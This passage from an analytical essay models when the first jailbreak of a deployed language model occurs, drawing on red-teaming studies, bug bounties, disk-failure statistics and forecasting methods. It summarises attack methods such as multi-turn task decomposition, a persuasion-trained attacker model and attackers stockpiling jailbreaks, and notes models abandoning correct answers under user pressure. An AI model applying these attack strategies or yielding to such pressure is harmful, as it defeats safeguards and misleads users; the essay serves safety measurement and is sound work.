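These figures measure a filter's misses, and a missed prompt may still fail to jailbreak the model. Of the prompts that the retrained detector missed, 43% produced no harmful answer. The dates are also partly artificial. Piet and colleagues generated about 3,000 of the jailbreak prompts by sampling from 76 methods on a public website, weighted by users' votes. They treated the day a method's votes peaked as the day it appeared. The dataset is therefore better evidence of how known methods spread than of when anyone first discovered them.

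### When nobody knows how the risk will change

A developer can't predict every new attack or faulty update, so A(t) is uncertain, and we have to average over it as we do for any common factor. The result depends on how long each change lasts.

With the earlier gamma factor of variance 1 and one expected jailbreak a day, the chance of three days without a jailbreak is 25% if the factor keeps one value throughout the release. If the factor takes an independent value every day, each day has a 50% chance of being clean, so the chance of three clean days is 12.5%. Over 30 days, the chances are 3.2% and about one in a billion, respectively. Fast changes average out, so over many days the time to the first jailbreak is close to exponential again. It stays far from exponential only if the changes last about as long as the wait itself.

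Disk drives provide evidence of slow changes in risk. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013–2026* (Amer and Long, 2026) analyses 504,624 hard drives run by the storage company Backblaze and forecasts each year's failures from earlier data. For well-observed drive models, ranges meant to contain 95% of the annual counts contained only 44% when the forecast ignored the fact that some years have unusually few or many failures. Allowing for such years, both across the fleet and for each drive model, raised this to 92%. One forecasting model without these year effects predicted more than twice as many failures as occurred in 2020, but in 2023 the fleet had 44% more failures than it predicted.

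If a developer could detect a change quickly, part of the unknown drift would become known. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tests monitors that check a classifier's scores for unusual patterns. In one test, attacks that fooled a classifier got scores indistinguishable from those of normal, harmless traffic. A different classifier, which the attacks were not designed to fool, gave them unusual scores, and the monitor detected the change in 14 of 40 runs. The experimenters chose the step at which the shift began, so the test provides little evidence about detecting gradual changes in real traffic.

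### Conversations that drift towards a threshold

The earlier random-walk model treated a jailbreak as a threshold at distance L, which each conversation approaches by independent random steps with diffusivity D. Now suppose something also pushes every conversation towards the threshold at speed V. The chance of a very early crossing is then multiplied by about

e^(VL/(2D))

so the push has roughly the same effect on the first incident as multiplying the number of conversations by this factor. *Competition of many searchers* (2023) likewise finds that a stronger push towards a target shortens the fastest search.

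In the earlier example, the median conversation took 10 hours to cross, and the first of a million took 11.1 minutes. Adding a push that would cover the whole distance in one hour by itself cuts the median time to 54 minutes, but it only cuts the time of the first crossing to 8.3 minutes. Even without the push, the first conversation to cross does so quickly because of an unusually lucky series of steps, so the push shortens its time much less than it shortens a typical conversation's.

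If the push varies unpredictably, it also makes the first-incident time more uncertain. *First Passage Time for Many Particle Diffusion in Space-Time Random Environments* (Hass, Corwin and Corwin, 2023) studies walkers that get the same random push whenever they are at the same place at the same time. It splits the first crossing time into two parts. The first is the time at which a single walker's chance of having crossed reaches 1/N, where N is the number of walkers. This part depends only on the shared pushes, and the rest comes from the walkers' independent steps. The two parts are nearly independent, so their variances add. Simulations with as few as 100 walkers agreed with the theory.

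The shared pushes don't change the statistics of a single walker's crossing time, so nobody could detect them by studying walkers one at a time. Their effect on the first crossing among many walkers can also be small. For a million walkers who start 1,000 steps from the threshold, combining Hass and colleagues' formula with the Gumbel scale for independent steps implies that the pushes add only about 4% as much variance as the independent steps do. But these pushes mostly cancel out because they change at every place and every step, whereas the effects of a flaw that lasted for weeks would not cancel out.

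The risk can rise during a conversation. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) tested three open models on two requests, with a second copy of each model playing a persistent user with a harmful goal. An automated classifier rated 85% to 100% of first answers as safe, but only 38% to 61% of sixth answers and 15% to 44% of 51st answers. The decline appeared in every combination of model and request, which suggests a common cause. It also continued after the simulated user's messages had become milder, so the conversation's history probably matters as well as the latest message.

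The share of safe answers can fall even while the hazard is falling, because the share also counts conversations that have already gone wrong. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and one of the requests, the share fell from 100% at the first answer to 55% at the sixth and 38% at the 51st. If no conversation returned to safe answers after an unsafe one, the chance of a first unsafe answer would be about 11% per answer until the sixth and below 1% afterwards. The hazard would have fallen, perhaps because the easiest conversations to break had already broken.

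Conversations may instead recover from drift. *Drift No More?* (2025) treats the gap between a model's behaviour and a reference model's as the sum of a systematic bias and bounded random noise, minus the effect of corrections such as reminders. In its experiments, the gap fluctuated around a stable level instead of growing without limit. If the distance to a jailbreak behaved the same way, the hazard in a long conversation would be roughly constant after an initial period.

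In a large fleet, this drift may barely change when the first incident happens. In Salmani and Lewis's tests, one model's first answer to one request was unsafe 15% of the time. Among a hundred such conversations, at least one would almost certainly start with an unsafe answer, before any drift could occur.

### What disk drives can and can't teach us

Engineers often describe the hazard of hardware as a bathtub curve, which is high at first because of defects, then low, then rises as parts wear out. The Backblaze drives follow this pattern for about seven years. The rates in the table come from Amer and Long's counts of failures and operating time.

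| Age of drive | Failures per 100 drive-years |
|---|---|
| First 3 days | 29 |
| Days 4 to 30 | 2.2 |
| Days 31 to 91 | 1.2 |
| Day 92 to 1 year | 1.0 |
| 1 to 2 years | 1.3 |
| 3 to 4 years | 1.7 |
| 6 to 7 years | 2.7 |
| 8 to 9 years | 1.8 |

Amer and Long describe this curve well as the sum of two Weibull hazards, one with shape 0.28 for early failures and one with shape 1.57 for wear-out. The early-failure hazard is larger until the drives are about four and a half months old. In a large fleet of new drives, the first failure therefore almost always comes from the early part of the curve, and the wear-out shape doesn't affect it. The rate after eight years is less certain because only 2% of the operating time comes from drives that old.

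Fitting a single Weibull law to each calendar year separately gives very different results. The shape parameter was 1.42 in 2014, when one unreliable Seagate model caused most of the failures. It was close to 1 from 2015 to 2021, and between 1.35 and 1.57 from 2022 as the fleet aged. Much of this variation reflects which drives Backblaze owned and how old they were.

Even with 13 years of daily records on Backblaze's drives, Amer and Long can't clearly separate the effects of ageing from those of calendar time. Backblaze usually installs all drives of one model within a year or two, so they reach the same age at about the same time. If many of them fail in their fourth year, they may have worn out, or something else may have happened to them that year. Different assumptions about the cause change the estimated chance that a drive survives 15 years by up to 18 percentage points. The same problem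 arises for a chatbot whose users mostly join at launch, because they gain experience as the release ages.

Some units may never fail in a particular way. *Prediction of Future Failures for Heterogeneous Reliability Field Data* (2020) fits the Backblaze data with a model in which only some drives can fail early, but all can wear out. In an AI fleet, the corresponding units are users who would never produce a jailbreak. In a large fleet, these users only lower the average risk, as in the earlier example with one risky user in 1,000. But if a release attracts two capable attackers on average, and they arrive independently, there is a 13.5% chance that it attracts none and never has a jailbreak.

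Such units are hard to identify from field data. Only about 6% of the Backblaze drives had failed by June 2026, but the others were still running or had left service, and many would have failed eventually. Similarly, a user who hasn't produced a jailbreak after a year may be harmless or may just not have succeeded yet.

The risk of a jailbreak changes for different reasons than the risk of a hardware failure. Model weights don't wear out, so a rising hazard would have to come from attackers, users or changes to the system. One published jailbreak can work for everyone within hours, whereas a drive failure doesn't spread to other drives in this way. Replacing a drive fixes only that unit, but a new filter can raise or lower the risk for the whole fleet at once.

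Backblaze also records every drive every day, including those that haven't failed, which makes these estimates possible. Pan and colleagues note that no comparable field record exists for AI agents. Such a record would have to include each failure, along with the amount of use, the software version and the settings at the time.

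## Do recorded jailbreak times fit any of these laws?

In a laboratory, researchers can log every attack on a model, including failed ones. Several recent studies have used such logs to measure when the first jailbreak occurs. They use methods from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that doctors use to study how long patients live. These methods can include tests that stop before a jailbreak occurs. If a researcher stops after ten failed attempts, the time to the first jailbreak is censored, meaning we know only that it is more than ten attempts.

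### Ten tries per request

In *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, Topol (2026) tested three small open models on 60 HarmBench requests. Topol sent each model each request up to ten times with identical wording, stopping at the first jailbreak.

| Model | Requests unbroken after 5 tries | After 10 tries | Jailbreaks in tries 1–5 | In tries 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
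| Phi-3 Mini | 57% | 48% | 26 | 5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 92% | 90% | 5 | 1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 97% | 93% | 2 | 2 |

For Phi-3 Mini, the average hazard fell from about 11% per try in the first half to about 3% in the second. Topol suggests that the early tries are a "vulnerability window" in which the safeguards weaken. A simpler explanation is that some requests were easier than others. Phi-3 Mini complied with 80% of the requests for misinformation but only 25% of those about illegal activities, so mostly hard requests were left after five tries. The same thing happened in the Best-of-N attacks.

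Topol describes the hazards of the other two models as largely constant, but this description is based on six jailbreaks for Llama and four for Qwen. Five of Llama's six came in the first five tries. If the hazard were constant, at least five of the six would come that early about 11% of the time, so the data are compatible with both a constant hazard and a steep decline.

Topol used a larger language model to judge the answers, and that judge's errors could explain much of the record for these two models. On 749 test cases, the judge agreed with human labels 76.5% of the time and disagreed 17.1% of the time, with the rest inconclusive. If it wrongly flagged a random 1% of refusals as jailbreaks, it would report a jailbreak within ten tries for 9.6% of requests that the model always refused, and the hazard would look constant. That 9.6% is about Llama's total and more than Qwen's.

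### Ten plans per task

In *Helpful to a Fault*, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) built an automated attacker to test AI agents, which can use tools such as email or a web browser. The attacker splits a harmful task into steps and pursues it over several turns. It tried up to ten plans for each of 176 prompts, with at most ten turns per plan, and stopped at the first plan in which the agent completed every step. Within ten plans, the attacker succeeded on about 29% of the prompts against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 85% against the open model Qwen3-Next. The prompts are four versions each of 44 tasks, so they provide less independent evidence than 176 separate tasks would.

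Talokar and colleagues measure time in whole plans. In Topol's experiment, the same prompt got different answers because the models sample at random. Talokar and colleagues turned this sampling off in most of the target models, so their waits mainly reflect differences between the attacker's plans. Both kinds of variation matter in a real fleet.

To measure the effect of language, they fitted a Cox model, which multiplies an unknown baseline hazard by a fixed factor for each language:

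h(s) = h₀(s) × (factor for the language)

Here s is the plan number, and each harmful task has its own baseline h₀. The 95% interval for the factor relative to English was 0.44 to 0.74 for Telugu on Qwen3-Next and 1.18 to 2.08 for Urdu on Gemini 3 Flash. Five of the 18 comparisons showed a clear difference from English, none of them involving GPT-5.1.

The Cox model is popular because it doesn't require choosing a distribution for the baseline, but for the same reason it can't show which extreme-value law applies. The fitted factors alone also can't predict a fleet's first-incident time. If a language multiplies every user's hazard by 0.57, near the middle of the range for Telugu, the first incident takes 1.75 times as long under a Weibull law with shape 1, but only 1.2 times as long with shape 3.

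### An attacker trained to succeed early

The shortest waits are in *PsychJail*, where Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to persuade other models in conversations of up to five turns. They tested it on 543 harmful requests against each of four open models. Between 63% and 71% of the requests succeeded on the first turn, depending on the model.

The hazard changed from turn to turn, and in different ways for different models, whereas under a geometric law it would stay constant. Against Llama 3.1 8B, the attacker succeeded on 67% of the requests in the first turn, 34% of the remaining ones in the second and 7% of those still left in the third. Against Mistral 7B, the figures were 63%, 76% and 28%.

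The attacker's training helps explain why so many successes came early. The researchers divided the attacker's reward for a success by the turn number, so a jailbreak on the fifth turn earned a fifth as much as one on the first. During training, the average first successful turn fell by roughly one to three turns, depending on the target. When the researchers removed the division, successes came later and slightly fewer requests succeeded. The lower tail of the onset times therefore depends on the attacker's goal as well as on the model. An attacker trying to avoid detection, for example, might proceed slowly on purpose.

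### Why ten attempts can't reveal a fleet's law

Among a million users, the time to the first incident depends on the part of the onset-time distribution F where F is about one in a million. With 60 requests, the smallest observable failure rate above zero is one in 60. Suppose one user in 10,000 arrives with a method that works on the first try. A random sample of 60 users would include none of these people 99.4% of the time, but a million users would include about a hundred.

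The doubling test for the shape of the lower tail also fails here, because it needs F(2t)/F(t) at times so early that few requests have succeeded. When 63% of requests have succeeded by turn one, the ratio of successes by turn two to successes by turn one can't exceed 1.6 under any law. The ratio in the PsychJail data is between 1.2 and 1.4, so it isn't good evidence for the Weibull shape of roughly 0.2 to 0.5 that it would otherwise suggest. Measuring time in units smaller than a turn might help, but attackers can only send whole messages.

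In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) address rare failures by counting how many answers a model generates to one prompt before the first unsafe one.

For each prompt, they calculate a lower bound on how many answers it takes to get an unsafe one, rather than estimating the prompt's elicitation probability. They set the bounds so that about 90% of prompts reach theirs without an earlier unsafe answer. They tested the method on about 99,000 sentence openings, which a small Llama model completed some 30 million times in total. The bounds held for close to 90% of the prompts. The unsafe answers were completions that an automated classifier labeled toxic, and they usually involved no attempt to get past a safeguard.

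A 90% bound is useful for one prompt but of little use for a large deployment. If 100 independently chosen prompts each run up to their bound, the chance that none of them fails earlier is 0.9^100, or about 0.003%. To cover a million prompts, the bound would have to fail for at most about one prompt in a million. The guarantee's margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of calibration prompts. At 95% confidence, the roughly 20,000 prompts in this experiment give a margin of at least 3 percentage points. Reducing it to one in a million would take around 20 trillion prompts. A sharper theorem could greatly lower this number, but calibration would still need millions of prompts.

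As with the simulated glasses, more data of the same kind may not settle the choice of distribution. *Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) recorded when nine models first abandoned a correct answer under pressure from a user. This is a different event from a jailbreak, but the dataset is much larger, with 36,951 turns. Over at most eight follow-up messages, Weibull, log-normal and log-logistic models predicted the failures about equally well, with prediction errors of 0.180, 0.180 and 0.187. They also ranked conversations by risk with almost identical accuracy. Of the three, only the log-normal leads to a Gumbel law for the earliest failure.

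Li and colleagues also found that the strength of some influences on the hazard changes during a conversation. Talokar and colleagues assumed that the effect of language stays the same from the first plan to the tenth. If that effect changes, their factors are averages over the ten plans and may not apply to the earliest failures.

### Hours of expert search

Experts search for universal jailbreaks over hours or days, so their records cover a much longer period than ten tries do. In the best-known example, testers at the UK AI Security Institute took 10 minutes to break one model and more than 7 hours to break another. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) says the testers broke the first model with a public attack they already knew. Only the longer time therefore includes a search for a new method.

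One wait per model is also weak evidence about each model's hazard. If both models had the same constant hazard, one wait would be at least 42 times as long as the other about 5% of the time by luck alone. Davies describes other large gaps, which make luck a less likely explanation. Testers needed about 5 hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Across the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to about 5 hours. Davies attributes the differences to deliberate investment in safeguards. In a public attack competition, more capable models were only slightly more robust, so a forecaster can't infer a new model's risk from its general ability.

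Bug bounties provide more hours but few successes. Participants in Anthropic's public bounty for Claude Fable 5 spent an estimated 1,000 hours, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. They found two task-specific jailbreaks, which suggests an average wait of 500 hours. With only two events, however, the 95% interval for that average runs from about 140 to 4,100 hours, even if we assume a constant hazard. They found no universal jailbreak, so the average wait for one was probably more than about 330 hours for these participants.

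SC Media also reports a private bounty with 2,000 submissions and no jailbreak, and a failed 20-hour attempt by the testing firm 10a Labs to produce ransomware with an older model behind Fable's safeguards. At a rate of one success per 500 hours, a 20-hour attempt would fail 96% of the time, so this failure is weak evidence about the hazard.

The total number of hours determines the chance of success only if the hazard is constant. Suppose an expert has, on average, an even chance of finding a jailbreak in 500 hours. The table compares two ways to spend 1,000 hours.

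| Law for one expert | One expert for 1,000 hours | 100 experts for 10 hours each |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 75% | 75% |
| Weibull, shape 3 | 99.6% | 0.06% |

With shape 3, the search has to build on earlier progress, so a hundred beginners working for one day each can't replace one person working on a long project. The 4,720 hours in the first Constitutional Classifiers programme could therefore be strong or weak evidence of safety, depending on how the participants divided the hours.

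Extreme value theory describes the earliest time among many similar sources, but expert attackers are few and differ greatly in skill. They also learn between releases. Davies says the institute's attacks became more sophisticated each time defences improved. A team that breaks a model in 7 hours today might have needed weeks two years ago, so its times on successive models don't come from one distribution. Members of a team also share ideas, so ten testers amount to fewer than ten independent sources.

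A fleet has the opposite mix, with millions of users who make little effort and perhaps a few hundred who make a lot. For single disallowed answers, the first success probably comes from the millions, because it can happen by chance. For a universal jailbreak, it more likely comes from the few hundred, in which case N in the formula should be the number of capable attackers. The limit laws for very large N may be poor approximations at that size.

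### One release, four dates for the first jailbreak

News reports and company statements cover real deployments, but they rarely agree on what counts as the first jailbreak. The date can therefore vary widely for a single release, as it does for Fable 5.

| Event | First date on record | Status |
|---|---|---|
| An old method still works | June 9, 2026, launch day | Claim by the security company 0DIN |
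| Someone announces a jailbreak | Shortly after launch | A hacker's claim, which Anthropic disputes |
| The developer confirms a bypass | By June 12 | Anthropic rates it minor |
| Someone finds a universal jailbreak | None by June 30 | Anthropic's statement |

The launch-day claim comes from Hall (2026), *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, on 0DIN's website. Hall writes that 11 jailbreaks already known to 0DIN worked on Fable 5 on day one, compared with 91 on Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. Hall treats 11 as a minimum because the model's suspension interrupted testing. 0DIN works in AI security and has an interest in showing that jailbreaks are common, but the large drop between models reflects well on Anthropic.

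If Hall is right, there was no waiting time to measure under 0DIN's definition. A method that exists before launch gives F a jump at time zero, so neither limit law applies. Neither law applies when researchers count whole attempts, either.

The hacker who announced a jailbreak, known as Pliny the Liberator, claimed to have obtained useful information on topics including cybersecurity and explosives. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the hacker had only got around Fable 5's conversational refusals and had not disabled the separate classifiers that guard against the most serious misuse. It also said that some of the published answers did not come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. Fable 5 automatically passes requests in sensitive areas to the weaker Opus 4.8, so a user can attack one model and receive an answer from another. A useful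 log would therefore have to record which model produced each answer.

Anthropic confirmed the bypass that Amazon researchers reported, and found that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the one exploit demonstrated in the report. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for all users on June 12 and restored access on July 1. The three weeks without a known universal jailbreak therefore include only about three days of public use, although expert testing continued. The model that returned had a new classifier that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time, so statistically July 1 began a second deployment with a different hazard.

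Hall attributes the suspension to a single viral jailbreak, while Anthropic says it followed the Amazon report. Someone compiling first-incident dates from headlines could easily merge these two events.

### How the public record distorts the waits

Publicly recorded jailbreak times start at launch, after the thousands of hours of testing that Anthropic describes. If the developer fixes what testers find, the recorded times have a thinner lower tail than those for the untested model.

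The amount of testing before launch also varies between releases. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the UK AI Security Institute, which helped test Fable 5, did not get the later Claude Mythos 5.1 before launch. If Mythos 5.1 were jailbroken sooner than Fable 5, the reason could be weaker safeguards, or that public attackers were the first to try methods the institute would have found.

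A few prolific attackers may account for many of the jailbreak announcements. If one person attacks every major model on launch day, the dates reflect how quickly that person works rather than how long jailbreaks take across millions of users. A delay because that person was on holiday could then be mistaken for an improvement in safety.

Some jailbreaks are also reported late or not at all. When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5, it launched a programme for reporting jailbreaks of the model on the bounty platform HackerOne. Such a programme can increase the number of reports even if the number of jailbreaks stays the same, so an analysis of data from before and after the launch would need to account for this.

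Leaving out unsuccessful attacks makes jailbreaks seem to come sooner than they do. Suppose that many similar releases each have a constant hazard with an average wait of 30 days, and someone follows each for 14 days. Only 37% of them will have a jailbreak in that time, and the average wait among those is 6.5 days, so a record of successes alone would make jailbreaks seem almost five times as fast as they are. Under a constant hazard, the correct estimate of the average wait is the total time at risk, including releases with no jailbreak, divided by the number of jailbreaks.

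### Attackers who wait for a better model

Some attackers may find a jailbreak and keep it secret. The essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that public attacks may make current safeguards look stronger than they are, because attackers save their best methods for more capable models.

It models one attacker who has a working jailbreak and decides how many months, Δ, to wait before using it. The chance that it still works halves every h months. The value of using it grows by one unit each time the models' capability doubles, which takes τ months. The expected value is then

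U(Δ) = (1 + Δ/τ) × 2^(−Δ/h)

Setting the slope to zero gives the best wait:

Δ = h/ln 2 − τ, or zero if this is negative

The essay and the table both use 4.3 months for τ. According to the research group METR, this is the doubling time for the length of tasks that AI models can complete.

| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best wait | Chance that it still works | Expected value (immediate use = 1) |
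|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 months | None, or almost none | 100% | 1.0 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 |
| 1 year | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 |
| 5 years | 6.9 years | 39% | 7.8 |

The essay cites a median survival time of five years for secret methods of exploiting software flaws. Jailbreaks may stop working much sooner. If 0DIN tested roughly the same methods on both models, only about one in eight of those that worked on Opus 4.8 still worked on Fable 5. But developers can probably block methods known to a security company more easily than ones an attacker has kept secret.

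The results depend heavily on the assumption about value. According to the essay, value might level off or grow faster than linearly. If value doubled with each doubling of capability, the attacker should wait forever when h is greater than τ and use the jailbreak immediately when h is smaller. The model also doesn't discount future gains. With a one-year half-life, an attacker who discounts them by about 5% a month would wait 5 months instead of 13. Competition could shorten the wait further, because another attacker might use the same method first and alert the developer.

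The essay also assumes that attackers plan strategically and that developers improve their safeguards after discovering new attacks. Its author thinks some well-funded groups are reasonably likely to be stockpiling jailbreaks, but gives no documented case. The model is best used to explain why the public record might be incomplete.

An attacker usually learns that a method works by trying it on the model, so the first jailbreak has already happened by then, even if the attacker saves the method for later use. Keeping the method secret delays its detection, possibly until a later model. If several attackers are waiting for the same jump in capability, they may all use their methods when a model with that capability launches. Its first few jailbreaks would then come almost together, even though the attackers found the methods independently over several years.

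### A test that uses several incidents per release

With only one first-incident time per release, we can't separate the shape of the law from differences between releases. For example, very uneven waits across releases could mean that each release follows a Weibull law with a shape below 1, or that each has a constant hazard but some are much riskier than others. Recording the first several independent discoveries in each release would let us tell these explanations apart.

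Suppose that F(t) is close to c × t^k for early failures, and let T₁ and T₂ be the times of the first two discoveries. If the sources are independent, (T₁/T₂)^k is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The number of sources, the constant c, and any common factor that multiplies every source's risk for the whole release all cancel. The ratio therefore gives information about the shape k even if nobody knows how risky the model is.

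| Shape k | Median of T₁/T₂ |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 25% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 71% |
| 3 | 79% |

With r discoveries per release, one can estimate the shape by dividing the time of the last discovery in each release by the time of each earlier one. The estimate is the number of these ratios divided by the sum of their logarithms. Thirty releases with five discoveries each would give 120 ratios and a 95% margin of error of about 18%, which is enough to distinguish a shape of 1 from a shape of 2.

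Telling a Weibull law from a Gumbel law requires data from releases of different sizes. Under a Weibull law, the estimated shape parameter should be the same for small and large releases. If onset times are log-normal with σ = 1, which leads to a Gumbel law, the estimate should rise from about 3.4 with a thousand users to 4.9 with a million. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 30 releases of each size.

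The same records could measure the common factor. If the shape is 1 and all releases are equally risky per hour of attack, the total effort until the fifth discovery should have a standard deviation across releases of about 45% of its mean. A much larger spread would show that some releases are riskier than others, or that the attackers' skill changed.

The definition of a jailbreak must stay fixed throughout the test. Two criteria in Anthropic's draft severity scale would be suitable if researchers always assess them as of launch day. These are how much capability the jailbreak adds and how many different tasks it works on. The ease of obtaining the method is less suitable because it changes when somebody publishes the method. An independent team should also repeat every reported jailbreak in a new conversation to rule out judge errors and lucky single answers.

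The time to the first jailbreak should be measured in hours attackers spend trying, starting with the first tests before launch and pausing whenever nobody has access. The records also need to include people who found nothing, and the safeguards and instructions in force at the time. Talokar and colleagues found that a simple safety instruction reduced their attacker's scores on harmful tasks by about 37% on one model, so changing the instructions can matter as much as changing the model.

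Copies of the first jailbreak would ruin the estimate of the shape, because they would make T₁/T₂ almost 1, as a very large shape would. Jailbreaks that use old methods also need to be counted separately. When Feng, Wu and colleagues replayed successful conversations from one model on the other three, the conversations worked between 41% and 67% of the time on average. Researchers could try a fixed collection of old methods on launch day and estimate the shape only from new discoveries.

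A developer can't responsibly leave a known jailbreak unrepaired in the public version until four more people have found one. A private bounty could avoid this problem by giving separate testers a copy with unchanged safeguards while the developer repairs the public version. The result would describe recruited attackers, and applying it to a whole fleet would still require estimating how many such attackers the fleet contains.

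At the rate in Fable 5's public bounty, finding five task-specific jailbreaks would take about 2,500 hours, roughly half the effort in the first Constitutional Classifiers programme. Finding five in each of thirty releases that are equally hard to jailbreak would take about 75,000 hours, which several companies could share. Models with weaker safeguards would take far less time. In the best-protected models, researchers may not find even one universal jailbreak per release. A single discovery in a release still helps to estimate the shape if researchers compare the discovery time with the total search time. A release with no discoveries helps to estimate only the rate.

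## How early, and how accurately, can the first incidents be forecast?

Before a launch, a developer often has only a test in which nothing went wrong. Such a test can't supply a date, but it does limit how high the failure rate can be. If each of n independent queries fails with probability p, the chance that all of them pass is (1 − p)^n, or about exp(−np). This falls to 5% when np reaches ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. A clean test of n queries therefore gives 95% confidence that

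p < 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Even a very large test with no failures can't rule out many failures in deployment. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations to forecast how often new ChatGPT models would misbehave. If none of them had contained a failure, the failure rate could still have been as high as 2.3 per million, or about 2,300 failures a day at a billion queries a day. Lowering that limit to one failure a day would take three billion queries without a failure.

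In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) use the same rule in reverse. They note that a behaviour with a true rate of about 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 samples. But one appearance may not be enough for anyone to recognise a new kind of failure. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would reliably catch a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. With about 700,000 conversations from one model, these assumptions gave a detectable rate of 0.0029%, nearly seven times the rule-of-three limit.

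A clean test also gives little assurance about the queries that follow. If every failure rate between 0 and 1 seemed equally plausible before a test of n queries, and all n were clean, the chance that the next m are also clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). This is about 50% when m = n, and a fleet that serves a billion queries a day would repeat the volume of a 1.3-million-query test in under two minutes. A developer who expected a low rate from the start would predict a longer wait, but the extra time would come from that expectation rather than the test.

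### Extending a line from the ten riskiest queries

A test that records only passes and failures treats a query that the model always refuses like one that it answers once in 10,000 attempts. Jones and colleagues get more out of a clean test by estimating each query's elicitation probability p, either from the probabilities the model assigns to words or by sampling many answers. They then convert it to a score:

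ψ = −log(−log p)

A probability of one in a billion has a score of −3.0, one in 1,000 has −1.9, 50% has 0.4 and 99% has 4.6. Any forecast made on this scale, however high or low, converts back to a probability between 0 and 1.

The next step is to sort the test queries by score and plot the ten highest. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries with a score above ψ. If the highest scores behave like those of a Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of this share is close to a straight line:

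log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer. To forecast the riskiest query in a deployment of n queries, look for the score Q(n) that one query in n exceeds. There S equals 1/n, so −log n = aQ(n) + b, and

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

Jones and colleagues mistakenly print this formula with a minus sign before b. Converting the score back gives −log p = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a). Since a is negative, the logarithm of the riskiest query's probability shrinks towards zero as a power of n.

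Suppose that in a test with 1,000 queries, the line gives a probability of 10^−12 for the one-in-100 query and 10^−9 for the one-in-1,000 query. The exponent has shrunk from −12 to −9, three quarters of its size, and the line implies that it will shrink by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in queries.

| Queries | Forecast for the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion |
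| 100,000 | 9 in a million |
| 10 million | 0.14% |
| 1 billion | 2.5% |

Jones and colleagues forecast three measures of risk from this line. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries, as in the table. Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure among all n answers.

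Only the aggregate risk leads to a date. The Gumbel law in this method describes the scores of the riskiest queries, not waiting times, and with new queries every time the wait is geometric whatever law the scores follow. What the date requires is the mean failure probability. If the line holds for all the risky queries, averaging p over it gives

p̄ ≈ e^b × Γ(1 + |a|)

In the example, a is about −8 and b is about −31.2, so p̄ is about 1.2 in a billion. At a billion queries a day, the median time to the first failure is 14 hours. Half of the expected failures come from the riskiest one in three million queries, and a 1,000-query test would almost certainly contain none of these.

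The date is sensitive to the slope. If the exponent fell to 70% of its size with each tenfold increase, instead of 75%, the median would be 3 hours, and at 80% it would be 3.5 days. These slopes are hard to tell apart with ten points.

### How large are the errors?

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model without safety training wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. Each forecast used 100 to 1,000 of these queries and was compared with the results for up to 90,000 others. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the test scores, which amounts to a log-normal distribution for −log p. The table shows the average errors converted to factors, so 10 means ten times too high or too low.

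| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 47 | 235 |
| Behaviour frequency | 6 | 4,500 |
| Aggregate risk | 19 | 330 |

A few very large misses raise these averages. The forecast of worst-query risk was within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. Underestimates are the more dangerous error for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

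Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular sentence or keyword. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether a keyword appeared anywhere in them. Their forecasts of worst-query risk were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. This result is encouraging because the test was closer to a real jailbreak.

The deployments in these experiments were at most three orders of magnitude larger than the tests. Forecasting from 1,000 test queries to a day with a billion queries means extrapolating across six. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend that far, since this requires only a little more extrapolation on a log-log plot, but a small error in the slope affects the forecast more as the distance increases. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, and their simulated attackers did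 not adapt to the model's answers.

### When the test lacks the dangerous kind of query

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) traces the error of the worst-query forecast to three causes. The first is chance variation in which queries end up in the test, which usually makes the forecast too high under the standard way of plotting the points. Second, the points may follow a curve instead of a line, which can make the forecast too high or too low. Third, the deployment may contain a rare and risky kind of query that the test happens to lack, which makes the forecast too low.

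They tried the forecast on real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They defined the risk as the probability that a model's answer begins with an offensive word, a simpler event than a jailbreak. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, they extrapolated from only 250 prompts to 2,050, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

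Jones and colleagues found that overestimates were more common. One model generated all their queries from one set of instructions, so a small sample probably contained most of the kinds of query in the larger one. Real users' queries are more varied, so the WildChat results are probably a better guide to a public release.

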